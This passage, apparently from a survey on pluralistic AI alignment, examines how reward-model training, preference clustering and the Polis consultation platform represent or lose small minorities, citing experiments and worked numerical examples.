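To keep out extreme viewpoints, Halpern and colleagues add a step that can remove a minority even after training has found it. They score each reward by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen rater, and call it an outlier if its score exceeds $\beta$ times the lowest possible score plus an allowance for calibration error. They prove that for $\beta \ge 2$, outliers hold at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the weight, and that removing them leaves an error of at most $(\sqrt\varepsilon + \frac{1}{\beta-1})^2$.

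But suppose 95% of people agree on an issue and 5% take the opposite side. A reward that fits the minority perfectly disagrees with random raters 19 times as often as the majority's reward. With $\beta = 11$, the procedure removes the minority's reward. The score measures how unpopular a view is, so a developer who wants to exclude harmful views needs another test.

### Working out how many people favour each answer

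Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for a single model that gives each answer about as often as people like it best. Let $w_i$ be the share of people whose favourite is answer $i$, and let $\pi_i$ be how often the model gives that answer. They set four conditions:

- Monotonicity: moving an answer up in some people's rankings never makes the model give it less often.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model gives it at least as often.
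- Population-proportional alignment: $\pi_i \ge \alpha w_i$ for every answer, where $\alpha$ is positive and may depend on the population.
- Population-bounded manipulability: by misreporting its preferences, a group can't raise $\pi_i$ for its favourite above $\gamma_1 w_i + \gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1$ is positive and $\gamma_1+\gamma_2=1$.

RLHF and Nash learning violate the last two conditions when nothing limits how far the model can move from its starting point, because a bare majority can then determine every reply. Giving a randomly chosen person's favourite reply would satisfy all four conditions with $\alpha=1$, but pairwise vote shares don't show how many people like each reply best.

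They do provide an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is answer $i$ prefers it in every comparison, so $w_i$ can't exceed the answer's worst result:

$$w_i \le u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(i \succ j), \qquad \pi_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

The second formula is the proposed rule. Since $u_i \ge w_i$, it guarantees $\alpha = 1/\sum_j u_j$, which a developer can calculate from the vote shares alone.

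In the four-person example, answer A's worst result is 50%, against C. B's worst is 25%, against A, and C's is 25%, against B. These limits add up to 100%, so the model gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, which matches people's first choices.

The rule is less accurate when every comparison splits evenly, as in the earlier example of two halves that rank three email drafts in opposite orders. All three limits are then 50%, so the model gives each draft a third of the time, even though the neutral draft is nobody's favourite, and $\alpha$ is 2/3. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee an $\alpha$ above $2/M$ for every population, where $M$ is the number of answers. With 20 answers, the favourite of half the population may appear only 5% of the time.

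This approach has no quota either, so a 2% group's favourite always gets some probability. But it uses only first choices, so a group whose favourite rarely appears has no claim to its second choice, even if it finds the other answers unacceptable.

The proven limit on manipulation is also loose, because it allows a 10% group to raise its favourite to as much as 55%. Measured gains were much smaller when Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films to simulate 100,000 comparisons. Misreporting raised a group's favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning, but by less than 0.1 under a version of their rule that moderately favours popular answers.

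The film experiment also shows that proportionality reduces how often people prefer the recommended film to a random one. Replacing $u_i$ with $u_i e^{\beta u_i}$ shifts probability towards popular answers as $\beta$ increases. At $\beta=0$, $\alpha$ was 0.49, and people preferred the recommended film 60% of the time. With RLHF they preferred it 78% of the time, but RLHF never recommended some films that were people's favourites, so its $\alpha$ was zero.

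Results with language models were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on simulated preferences from two groups, 80% and 20% of the population. With only two options, the formula reproduces this split exactly, so $\alpha$ should be 1. The trained model scored 0.50 when the groups differed over a friendly or unfriendly style, and 0.14 when they differed over the level of expertise. A model given standard training scored 0.38 and 0.13. Another language model classified the outputs, which added noise, but shortfalls this large suggest that training can lose much of the target's proportionality.

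### From a set of rewards to a reply

A developer with a proportional set of rewards still has to decide how to use it to generate replies. Of the options described earlier, sampling one reward for each reply gives users from a 2% group about an 18% chance of seeing their group's answer at least once in ten replies. Letting users choose a reward means they don't have to wait for that answer, but only if one of the rewards suits them and they can find it. Rewards trained on anonymous votes have no labels to help users find the right one, and set 2 of the email example contains no suitable reward.

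*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) represents the reward of each person on a jury as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions. A language model writes several candidate answers, each juror's reward is used to rank them, and a voting rule picks one. To keep up with changing values, developers recruit new people and estimate only their weights, leaving the shared functions unchanged.

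Freedman tested this with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, setting their values by hand on six moral dimensions, such as care, loyalty and purity. The fitted rewards put 86% to 91% of answer pairs in the right order. Juries of 30 then voted on three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, under four voting rules. Juries from a single century elected the same answer under every rule in seven of nine cases. Mixed juries, with ten jurors from each century, did so on only one of the three questions.

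On gender equality, the mixed juries most often elected the 16th-century juries' favourite under plurality voting, which counts first choices, and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. Under Borda scoring and Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise majority wins, they most often elected the 20th-century favourite. The answer that 21st-century juries preferred was never the mixed juries' most frequent winner, on any question or under any rule, even though 21st-century jurors had accurate rewards and made up an equal third of the jurors. This test used only three questions and invented jurors, but it shows how a vote can undo the benefit of representing people separately, because it produces one answer for everyone.

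A minority can also be left out before the vote. A random jury of 30 people has a 55% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Even if the group has a juror, the vote can't help the group unless the language model has written an answer it wants.

Simulation-augmented generation, which Milli and colleagues proposed in 2026, tries to include several viewpoints in one answer. When a user asks a contentious question, the system chooses a relevant population, such as the user's country, prompts language-model simulations of individual people for what matters to them, and combines the responses. To save time, a router selects only a few of the simulated people to prompt, perhaps 10 out of 1,000.

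Kraiczy and colleagues study how to choose the responses. Their condition applies to every group of at least $\ell n/k$ simulated people and every response the router didn't select. At least $\ell$ selected responses must each give some member of the group at least as much reward as the unselected response gives the group's least satisfied member. Unlike a fixed clustering, the selection changes with the prompt, so people who disagree about most things but agree about military service can be represented as a group when someone asks about military service.

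In tests on political questions and personal advice, the method satisfied this condition more often than k-means-based or random selection. The tests measured only how well it represented the simulated people, so a real minority that the simulations portray badly could still go unrepresented. The condition also covers only the selected responses. Kraiczy and colleagues leave combining them to future work, and a model that writes the final answer could reduce a minority's response to half a sentence or omit it.

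### How small a group each method protects

| Method | Smallest group with a guarantee | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional clustering | $1/k$ of people, if one centre suits them all better | For at least one member, a centre not much further away than that alternative |
| Ranking compression | $1/k$ of people, if they share an opinion | An output ranking that contains the opinion |
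| Pairwise calibration | none | Only the average error over all comparisons |
| Population-proportional alignment | any size | At least $\alpha$ times the group's share of replies, for its favourite answer |
| Random jury | none | Nothing, since the group may have no juror or lose the vote |
| Simulation-augmented generation | $1/k$ of simulated people, if they share a response they value | A selected response that at least one member values as much |

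Dropping the clusters makes the $1/k$ threshold easier to reach without lowering it, because people have to agree on only one opinion. But the opinions of people who agree on many things may then be spread across several outputs.

### What clusters still do better

One practical advantage of clusters is that each reply takes less computation. Once a system has placed a user in a cluster, it runs only that cluster's model. Showing the full range of a calibrated set means running every model on every prompt, and simulation-augmented generation consults several simulated people each time. The amount of computation needed for training differs less, because both clusters and calibrated sets need one round of training for each reward.

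A cluster is also easier to interpret, because a developer can count its members, look at what they agree on and ask them whether the summary is fair. In a calibrated set, each reward after the first is trained using the errors of those before it, so it may not correspond to anyone's views. Freedman's juries are an exception, since each vote comes from a reward fitted to one person.

The methods differ less in how easily they can be checked. If the possible centres form a finite list, a developer can test whether a clustering is in the core by counting, for each alternative centre, the people who would be better off. Ranking compression can be checked with similar counts if everyone has supplied a complete ranking. Calibration is harder to check because estimating the true split of opinion on each comparison takes several raters, and a developer can't tell from a low average error whose opinions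 are missing.

A developer who knows which rater made each choice can combine the two approaches by training a calibrated set and then testing it as if it were a clustering. In the email example, set 2 passes the calibration test perfectly. But the 200 people who want casual, long emails meet the quota for five rewards, and each of them disagrees with the nearest reward on half of the questions. They would have no disagreements with a reward for casual, long emails, so they form a blocking coalition and set 2 fails the second test.

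## Controlled experiments with artificial minorities

Researchers need to know who belongs to a minority to measure how a method affects it. Most therefore create the minority themselves by writing rules that determine which answers each simulated person prefers. Tests of clustering algorithms more often use existing datasets, which contain groups the researchers did not create.

### What proportionality costs on three datasets

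Chen and colleagues compared k-means++ with two other algorithms, Greedy Capture and Local Capture. Local Capture keeps changing the centres until no quota-sized group could get closer to a different centre by more than a chosen factor $\alpha$. This local search may never finish, but if it does, the result is in the $\alpha$-core. The tests used Euclidean distance, and any data point could be a centre.

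| Dataset | Contents | Proportionality of k-means++ | k-means cost of Local Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species | always in the core | about the same as k-means++ |
| Diabetes | 768 patients | sometimes outside the core | higher, but mostly of the same order of magnitude |
| KDD | 100,000 records of network traffic | worse than Local Capture by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times as high |

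Local Capture always reached the core on Iris and came within a factor of 1.01 of it on Diabetes. The conflict on KDD is severe even after accounting for squaring, because a squared-distance objective 1,000 to 10,000 times as high means typical distances are about 30 to 100 times as long. Greedy Capture performed much like Local Capture on KDD, so the high objective isn't specific to the local search.

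Chen and colleagues suspect that outliers cause the conflict on KDD. Normal traffic and two types of attack make up 98.3% of the records, and the other 20 attack types share the remaining 1.7%. With ten centres, a group needs at least 10% of the records to be entitled to one, so none of the rare attack types qualifies. If the outliers are rare attacks, which the experiment didn't check, k-means++ serves them better than a proportional algorithm does, but leaves much larger groups worse off.

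A few extra centres removed most of the conflict between proportionality and the k-means objective. Chen and colleagues pooled the centres from k-means++ and Local Capture on KDD, then deleted them one by one while keeping the set within 1.2 times Local Capture's proportionality factor and 1.5 times the k-means++ objective value. For every $k$ up to 10, they needed at most $k+3$ centres. If the result carries over to preference data, a developer who can train 13 reward models instead of ten may therefore not have to choose between the two aims. However, the true violations may be larger than those measured, because a coalition on KDD could choose only from 400 sampled alternatives.

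How much proportionality worsens a clustering also depends on what people want from a cluster. Greedy Capture beat k-means++ on these datasets when Caragiannis and colleagues measured distance to fellow cluster members. None of the three datasets contains anyone's preferences.

### One reward and a growing majority

*MaxMin-RLHF* is the usual starting point for reward models. Its smaller experiment trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while max-min training produced reviews both positive and short. The experiment does not show what happens when no single review can satisfy both groups.

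In the larger experiment, the researchers used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and simulated the raters by giving GPT-4 a description of each group's preferences. They trained a single reward model on different mixtures of two groups' preferences and measured how often its ranking of two answers matched each group's. The last column is calculated from the other figures and weights the groups by size.

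| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the damage occurs as soon as the groups become unequal. The minority loses 21.6 points when the ratio goes from 1:1 to 2:1, and only another 6.8 when it goes from 2:1 to 10:1. A group with a third of the raters is already worse off than it would be with a random reward. This fits the theorem that pooled training averages the groups' choices, because when two groups want opposite answers, the average favors the larger group.

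The average per person is slightly higher at 10:1 than at 1:1, so a developer who checked only that figure would notice nothing wrong. The paper's overall figure, which weights the two groups equally, falls to 56.8%, but computing it requires knowing who belongs to which group.

The researchers then trained language models on these rewards. GPT-4 compared their answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's preferences. These are the average win rates over three pairs of groups:

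| Training | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Max-min beats the 10:1 model by almost 12 points for the minority without doing worse for the majority. But the paper describes learning the max-min rewards from groups of equal size, so the 1:1 model is a fairer comparison, and there the advantage is about four points. With 50 prompts, an average of three win rates has a standard error of roughly four points, so that advantage could be due to chance. The reward accuracies are the stronger evidence in this experiment, but they show that a single reward fails, not that max-min training works.

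### Max-min training with a small minority

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with different minority shares. Max-min training came close to parity between the groups only when the minority share reached about 20%. Below that, the minority's reward was based on too few comparisons, so the language model was trained on a poor description of what the group wanted.

This 20% is an approximate reading from one simulated task, so it shouldn't be treated as a general threshold. The researchers also told the algorithm which group each comparison came from, so the figure doesn't show how large a group must be for an algorithm to detect it. With unlabelled data, errors in sorting people into groups would add to the errors in estimating their reward.

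In their main experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues compared max-min training with SharedRep-RLHF, which learns traits common to all groups from everyone's data. For the film reviews, they reversed the roles, so the majority wanted short reviews and the minority gave a weight of 70% to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. A second task used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted patient, step-by-step explanations, but both gave a weight of 20% to correct answers. The table gives the minority's average score. The model in the last row trained on the groups' true scores instead of learned rewards.

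| Minority share | Reviews: max-min | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: max-min | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True scores | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On film reviews, the max-min score rises gradually, with no jump at 20%, where it is still 0.135 below what true scores would achieve. SharedRep does better with a 1% minority than max-min does with a 20% one, so learning from the majority helped more than having 20 times as much minority data. The majority's score also rose, from 0.523 to 0.750 at a minority share of 20%. But the experiment suits the method, because both groups wanted brevity and the model could learn something the minority valued from the majority's data.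 Mukherjee and colleagues also chose the number of shared traits after comparing results for several values, which may slightly inflate SharedRep's results.

The mathematics results are harder to interpret. SharedRep does much better than max-min when the minority's share is 10% or less. At 5%, judged by the minority's standards, its answers beat those of the model trained on true scores 25% of the time, compared with 5% for max-min. Max-min is ahead at 15% and 20%. This may be because making the groups share traits distorts each group's reward, which outweighs the benefit of sharing once the minority has enough data of its own.

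However, SharedRep's score falls as the minority grows, and max-min does worse at 5% than at 1%. More data about a group shouldn't make its reward less accurate. The results therefore probably vary between training runs by much more than the published margins of 0.002 to 0.004, and we can't tell from these figures where max-min overtakes SharedRep.

The third task was dialogue, with 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless answers. The majority cared mostly about harmlessness and the minority only about helpfulness. A 1% minority here has about 100 comparisons, the same number as the group of 20 people in the earlier example. SharedRep raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The majority already had the lower score, so SharedRep made the worst-off group worse off, whereas the max-min objective is to raise the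 lowest score. However, the majority's win rate rose slightly under SharedRep, from 41% to 43%.

### Experiments in which the algorithm has to find the groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* tested group detection in an easy case. It mixed 60 simulated users, 30 from each of two groups, and used expectation-maximisation to fit two reward models. After four rounds, the algorithm had assigned every user to the correct group.

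*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* reports a small simulation of a method called PA-RLHF, with 60 raters and 971 comparisons. The raters were split into three groups of 20, which wanted concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. The paper calls one group the majority and the other two minorities, but since all three were the same size, the results can't show any effect of group size.

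| Group, as the paper labels it | Single reward | PA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Minority | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The single reward was less accurate than a coin flip, so it is a weak baseline. Its poor accuracy may be partly due to its design, since it had 768 weights and only about 730 comparisons to learn them from. The overall improvement of 21 points is too large to be due to chance. The paper also emphasises that the gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed from 15.9 points to 9.6, but this is less certain because each group had only about 80 test comparisons, which gives each accuracy a standard error of more than five points. The group labelled the majority also went from best served to worst served.

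PA-RLHF found the groups only approximately. Its clusters had an adjusted Rand index of 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement with the true groups and 0 means chance. The groups also preferred answers of different lengths, and the algorithm received the length of each user's preferred answers as an input, which made the task easier.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their result about binary choices on a harder problem. They simulated three personality types that chose between short descriptions of behaviour, such as "act wild and crazy". Two types had exactly opposite preferences and each made up 30% of users, while the third made up 40%. Each user made a single choice, from either two or three options.

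| Method | Opposite type A | Opposite type B | Remaining type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

As the theory predicts, choices between two options barely helped the opposing types, and adding a third option helped more. But three-way choices also carry more information, and they improved a simpler k-means method too, by one or two points for these types. Even with three options, EM-DPO closed only about a quarter of the gap between one shared model and models trained with known types. The models trained with known types also had more data, so some of the remaining gap is not due to failure to detect the types.

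Their other experiment drew on real opinion polls from four countries. It simulated 1,500 people who answered 32 questions each, with Britain as the smallest group.

| Method | Britain (15%) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Separate models, true countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

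Britain gained most from EM-DPO, almost three points, while Indonesia and Mexico lost a little. Knowing everyone's true country improved accuracy by only one point on average, apparently because the countries' answers overlap so much that separate models add little. In the personality experiment, by contrast, knowing the types added more than 20 points for each of the opposing types. Experiments with opposite preferences may therefore exaggerate what clustering can gain when groups agree about most things.

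These accuracies don't show whether Britain got its own cluster, because the researchers picked whichever trained model worked best for each country, and two countries could have the same best model. EM-DPO produced larger reward margins than the models trained using the true country labels, but its accuracy was no better overall, so the larger margins may only mean that its models made more confident predictions.

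Chidambaram and colleagues also used min-max regret to combine the models from EM-DPO into one. A group's regret is how much less reward it gets from the combined model than from its own model, and the method is designed to make the largest regret as small as possible. In the opinion experiment, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a model trained on everyone's data without clustering. In the personality experiment, the figures were 3.44 and 4.14.

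In the opinion experiment, Mexico had the largest regret, with 30% of users, even though Britain was smaller. The group with the largest regret is therefore not necessarily the smallest. But the method calculates regret for the clusters that EM-DPO found, so if EM-DPO absorbed a group into a larger cluster, the method has no separate regret figure to reduce for that group.

### Clustering people who form no clear groups

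Kim and colleagues, who developed PREC, simulated 30 users without assigning them to groups. Each user divided a total weight of 1 among three qualities of a simulated robot's movement, such as stability and energy efficiency, and marked short recordings as good or bad. Preferences could therefore vary continuously, and there was no true number of clusters.

The experiments used the silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when users are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. With 50 labels per user, PREC scored 0.64 for two clusters, hardly better than the best alternative at 0.62. For five clusters, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative 0.27. That alternative estimated each user's weights separately and then ran k-means on them, and it did worse even though it was given the three qualities that mattered. When clusters are small, errors in estimating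 individual users' weights are large compared with the distances between clusters, and learning the groups and rewards together reduces those errors.

Kim and colleagues then trained one robot controller for each cluster. With three or five clusters, PREC did better than using a single shared controller or giving each of the 30 users a separate one, both on average and for the worst-off 30%. This held for all four simulated robots, and mostly held when the researchers added noise that altered 16% or 28% of the labels. *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics*, an ICML 2026 abstract about PREC, also reports higher overall welfare than either alternative. These results are good evidence that pooling similar people works better than treating everyone separately when each person supplies only 50 or 100 labels.

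With only 30 users, the results are weaker evidence about minorities. The worst-off 30% are nine people, whose average can hide one or two who fare very badly, and a 2% minority would be less than one person.

The experiment also tested the leaky M-step, which gives every user a small weight in the clusters they don't belong to. It raised the average score of the worst-off 30% from 0.364 to 0.481 on one robot, and by 0.01 to 0.03 on the other three. Each outsider had a weight of 0.05, so with 30 users, outsiders supply 31% of the total weight in a cluster of three. With 1,000 users, they would supply 71% in a cluster of 20, so a developer with more users would need a much smaller leak to keep a small group's reward based mainly on that group's preferences.

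### Small groups with labels and large groups without

The experiments differ in whether the algorithm had to find the groups itself, and this changes what their results mean for small minorities.

| Experiment | Smallest group | Did the algorithm have to find the groups? | Clusters or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MaxMin-RLHF*, test of detection | 50% | yes | 2, the true number |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 1% | no | 2, the true number |
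| PA-RLHF | 33% | yes | 3, the true number |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, personalities | 30% | yes | 4, for three true types |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, polls | 15% | yes | 4, the true number |
| Kim and colleagues | none planted | yes | 2, 3 or 5 |

In the experiment with minorities of 1% to 10%, the algorithm received each person's group label. In the experiments where it had to find the planted groups itself, the smallest group had at least 15% of the users. None of these studies tested whether an algorithm can find a 2% group and then learn its preferences. A developer can't assume that it can, since the earlier calculations suggest that both steps are hard with a few comparisons per person. Only PA-RLHF searched for the number of clusters. It tried two to six and chose the correct number, three, but the groups were equal in size, so the search didn't test whether a small group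 would be missed.

These experiments also don't measure absorption directly. Absorption occurs when there are more positions than centres, and none of the studies planted more groups than the number of clusters it allowed. The KDD test of extra centres comes closest, with 23 types of traffic and at most ten centres, but Chen and colleagues didn't report which types ended up without a centre. The reward-model experiments do show that a single reward can get a group's preferences backwards, even when that group makes up a third of the raters.

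A direct test with simulated raters would take relatively few resources. An experimenter could create six groups, one with 2% of the raters, have each rater make five comparisons, and fit between two and ten reward functions without using the group labels. The experimenter would then report which reward functions the members of the 2% group are assigned and how well these predict their choices, with enough repetitions to show how much the results vary by chance.

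Such a test could also include a quota, which none of the reward-model experiments described here has. They separate the groups, maximise the lowest reward or minimise the largest regret, but none requires the trained rewards to be in the core. The calibrated reward sets of Halpern and colleagues don't entitle any group to a reward either. These studies therefore measure the trade-off between the core and the ordinary clustering objective only on data about flowers, patients and network traffic.

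Simulated groups are also more uniform than real ones. All members of a simulated group follow the same rule, apart from some random noise, and the rules mostly concern length, tone or style. Ali and colleagues found that real people who share a demographic label agree much less. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably vary continuously instead of falling into a fixed number of types.

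Even the experiment based on polls erases minorities within each country before any algorithm can find or absorb them. The researchers generate the data by drawing each simulated person's answer to each question separately from the national results. In Mexico, 84% of people supported using the army against drug traffickers and 13% opposed it. Suppose the same 13% also made up the minority on a second question. In the simulation, only 1.7% of people would give both minority answers, and they would do so by coincidence.

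## What deployed opinion-clustering platforms show

Public consultation platforms use clustering algorithms to sort real people whose true groups nobody knows. The best documented platform is Polis, open-source software developed by the Computational Democracy Project, a US non-profit. Governments in Taiwan, Finland and the UK have used it, and so has Anthropic. Polis sorts participants into two to five opinion groups. The published method shows where in this process a minority can lose its own group, but none of the studies below measures how often this happens.

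### Which statements people vote on

The organiser of a Polis conversation writes some opening statements. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on one statement at a time, and can add their own. Even at this stage, a small group can be disadvantaged if other participants never see the statements that distinguish it.

Organisers can reject statements that participants submit, and *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) found that they had rejected about 45% of them across 119 conversations. There is some evidence that they weren't mainly suppressing dissent. Rejected statements drew 9.3 points less agreement than others in the same conversation, but mostly because more people passed on them, and disagreement was not significantly higher. This comparison covers only statements that at least ten other people had voted on, so it leaves out anything organisers removed before others saw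 it.

Polis also decides which statement each person sees next. The chance of showing a statement is proportional to

$$\big[\,a\,(1-p)\,(1+E)\,(1+8\cdot 2^{-S/5})\,\big]^2$$

where $S$ is the number of votes so far, $a$ and $p$ are the estimated shares of people who agree and pass, and $E$ measures how strongly the statement separates people on Polis's two-dimensional map of opinions. The last factor favours new statements.

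Suppose ten people have voted on a statement and only its author agrees. If the other nine disagreed, Polis is 30 times less likely to show it next than a statement with ten agreements and the same $E$. If the other nine passed, perhaps because the statement concerns a disability they know little about, Polis is about 900 times less likely to show it. $E$ makes Polis more likely to show statements that divide people, but only if the division falls along the two dimensions on the map.

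According to Gelauff, Polis has not always used this weighting. Every statement had an equal chance until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug.

### Filling in the missing votes

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the developers' account of the method, describes how the software turns votes into positions. The software codes agreement as 1, a pass as 0 and disagreement as −1. If someone hasn't voted on a statement, it fills the gap with the average of others' votes on that statement.

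Suppose 90% of people agree with a statement (coded as 1) and a 10% minority disagrees (coded as −1). The average vote is 0.8, so Polis assigns 0.8 to a minority member who never saw the statement. That value is 0.2 from the majority's position and 1.8 from the position of the minority members who voted. Grossi objects to this step on democratic grounds because it attributes views to people who never expressed them.

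Gelauff estimates that the median participant voted on only 15% of the statements available to them in conversations where organisers kept admitting new statements, compared with 93% in conversations with a short, fixed list.

People who vote on fewer statements tend to appear closer to the centre of the map. If someone votes on a random share $f$ of the statements, their distance from the centre is on average $f$ times what it would be with a full set of votes. Polis partly corrects for this by multiplying the distance by $1/\sqrt f$, which leaves $\sqrt f$ of the full distance. That is 39% for someone who votes on 15% of the statements and 96% for someone who votes on 93%. A minority whose members vote on fewer statements can therefore look more moderate than it is. Small and colleagues call the correction "somewhat ad hoc" and note that it can also overshoot, because Polis tends to show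 the most divisive statements first.

Polis leaves anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes off its opinion map, because they would clump together in the middle. Gelauff found exceptions for participants who have voted on every available statement and for very small conversations. Nearly 2,000 people took part in a 2015 consultation on regulating Uber in Taiwan, and 1,238 remained after this rule was applied and rejected statements were removed. Across the conversations in Gelauff's study, at least a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and fewer than one in ten came back.

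Nobody reports whether the people removed think differently from those who stay. If they do, the rule can reduce a group's share of participants. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants belong to a minority, and 60% of them leave before their seventh vote because few statements interest them, compared with 25% of everyone else. The minority's share then falls from 5% to 2.7% before clustering starts.

### From a map to two to five groups

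Polis uses PCA to reduce the votes to two dimensions. In the Uber consultation, the first dimension captured 22% of the variance and separated supporters of Uber from opponents. The second captured 6.2% and mostly reflected attitudes to regulation. The map left out the other 72%. Much of that was probably noise, but by the threshold derived earlier, it would also include any issue on which only a small group differed from the rest, unless that group's votes were very far from everyone else's.

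Polis then runs k-means twice. The first run sorts people into 100 fine clusters, mainly to speed up the display. The second combines these into two to five opinion groups, and Polis picks the number of groups with the highest average silhouette score. A new number must score best four times in a row before Polis adopts it, so a minority that arrives late may not get a group before voting closes.

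A person's silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is their average distance to their own group and $b$ is their average distance to the nearest other group. Choosing the number of groups by this score can miss a minority that k-means would otherwise find. Suppose two camps, each with 45% of people, are 10 units apart. A 10% minority is 3 units from one camp and 10 from the other, and members of the same camp or minority are 1 unit apart on average. If the minority has its own group, members of the nearby camp score only 0.67 because another group is so close. If the minority joins that camp, the camp's original members score 0.86. The average over everyone is 0.77 with three groups and 0.87 with two, so Polis would choose two. For three groups to score higher, a 10% minority has to be more than about 4.7 units from the nearby camp, and a 2% minority more than about 6.9.

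### How many groups Polis reports

Gelauff collected data from 271 Polis conversations and studied the 119 that had at least 100 voters, a single clear voting period and no signs of unreliable votes. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements. Among the exports that included a number of groups, three quarters had two groups.

Gelauff then recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, using the same range of two to five.

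| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recalculated (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 10.7% |

The two numbers agreed in 70 of 112 conversations. The recalculation found more groups in 33 and fewer in nine.

Polis's final groups can differ from groups recalculated from the final votes alone because Polis updates its results while people vote, starting each calculation from the previous result. Its groups therefore depend on the order in which votes and moderation decisions arrived. The engine's random starting point doesn't explain the differences, because Gelauff tried six starting points in each of 180 conversations and got identical results in 97.8% of cases.

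Gelauff also tried to reproduce the groups participants were assigned to, but could not do so "in any meaningful way". The exported data contain only the final state, not the earlier ones that led to it, and Gelauff encountered several bugs in the code. So if an organiser tells a government that the public falls into two camps, nobody can recreate that result from the published votes.

These findings don't show that Polis erases minorities. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated numbers are more accurate, and an extra group may be half of a divided majority rather than a neglected minority. The sample contains only the 119 conversations whose data Gelauff could find online, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them. But Polis can't choose fewer than two groups, so a report of two groups is weak evidence that only two positions exist.

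The exports list each participant's final group, so a researcher could test the reported groups for fairness without reproducing them. The researcher would look for a large set of people whom a different centre would suit better. Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis after voting closes, and this test could be part of it.

### What a quota would protect

Polis doesn't apply a quota. The following figures are inferred from the theory of proportional clustering and give the size a group would need to claim a centre in the median conversation of 332 people if Polis did apply one.

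| Opinion groups | Hare quota | Droop quota |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 166 people (50%) | 111 people (more than 33.3%) |
| 5 | 67 people (20%) | 56 people (more than 16.7%) |

With two groups, a united third of the participants could be just too small to have a claim. Even with five groups, the most that Polis allows, a 10% minority would have no claim, because it would need ten.

A fairness rule added to the last step would therefore do little for small minorities unless the platform also raised its limit of five groups, and it couldn't recover a disagreement that the two-dimensional map had already dropped. So an organiser who wants to use the votes to train reward models should start from the original votes instead of Polis's groups.

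### A consensus score that depends on the groups

Polis has a safeguard for groups that it does recognise. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains a score that ranks statements by their support across groups. For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees with the statement, and then multiplies these probabilities:

$$\text{consensus} = \prod_{g} \frac{1+\text{agreements in } g}{2+\text{votes in } g}$$

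The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted.

The score multiplies the groups' agreement rates, so every group has the same influence on it, whatever its size. If 90% of one group and 10% of another agree with a statement, the score is about 0.09, even if the first group is ten times as large. If 70% of both agree, the score is 0.49. A small group that unites against a statement can therefore keep it out of the list of consensus statements.

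A minority absorbed into a larger group loses this power. Suppose two camps have 475 members each and a minority has 50. In each camp, 90% agree with a statement, and the whole minority disagrees. If Polis puts the minority in its own group, the statement scores about 0.02. If it puts the minority in one of the camps, agreement in that group falls only to 81%, so the same votes give a score of 0.73 and the statement looks like common ground.

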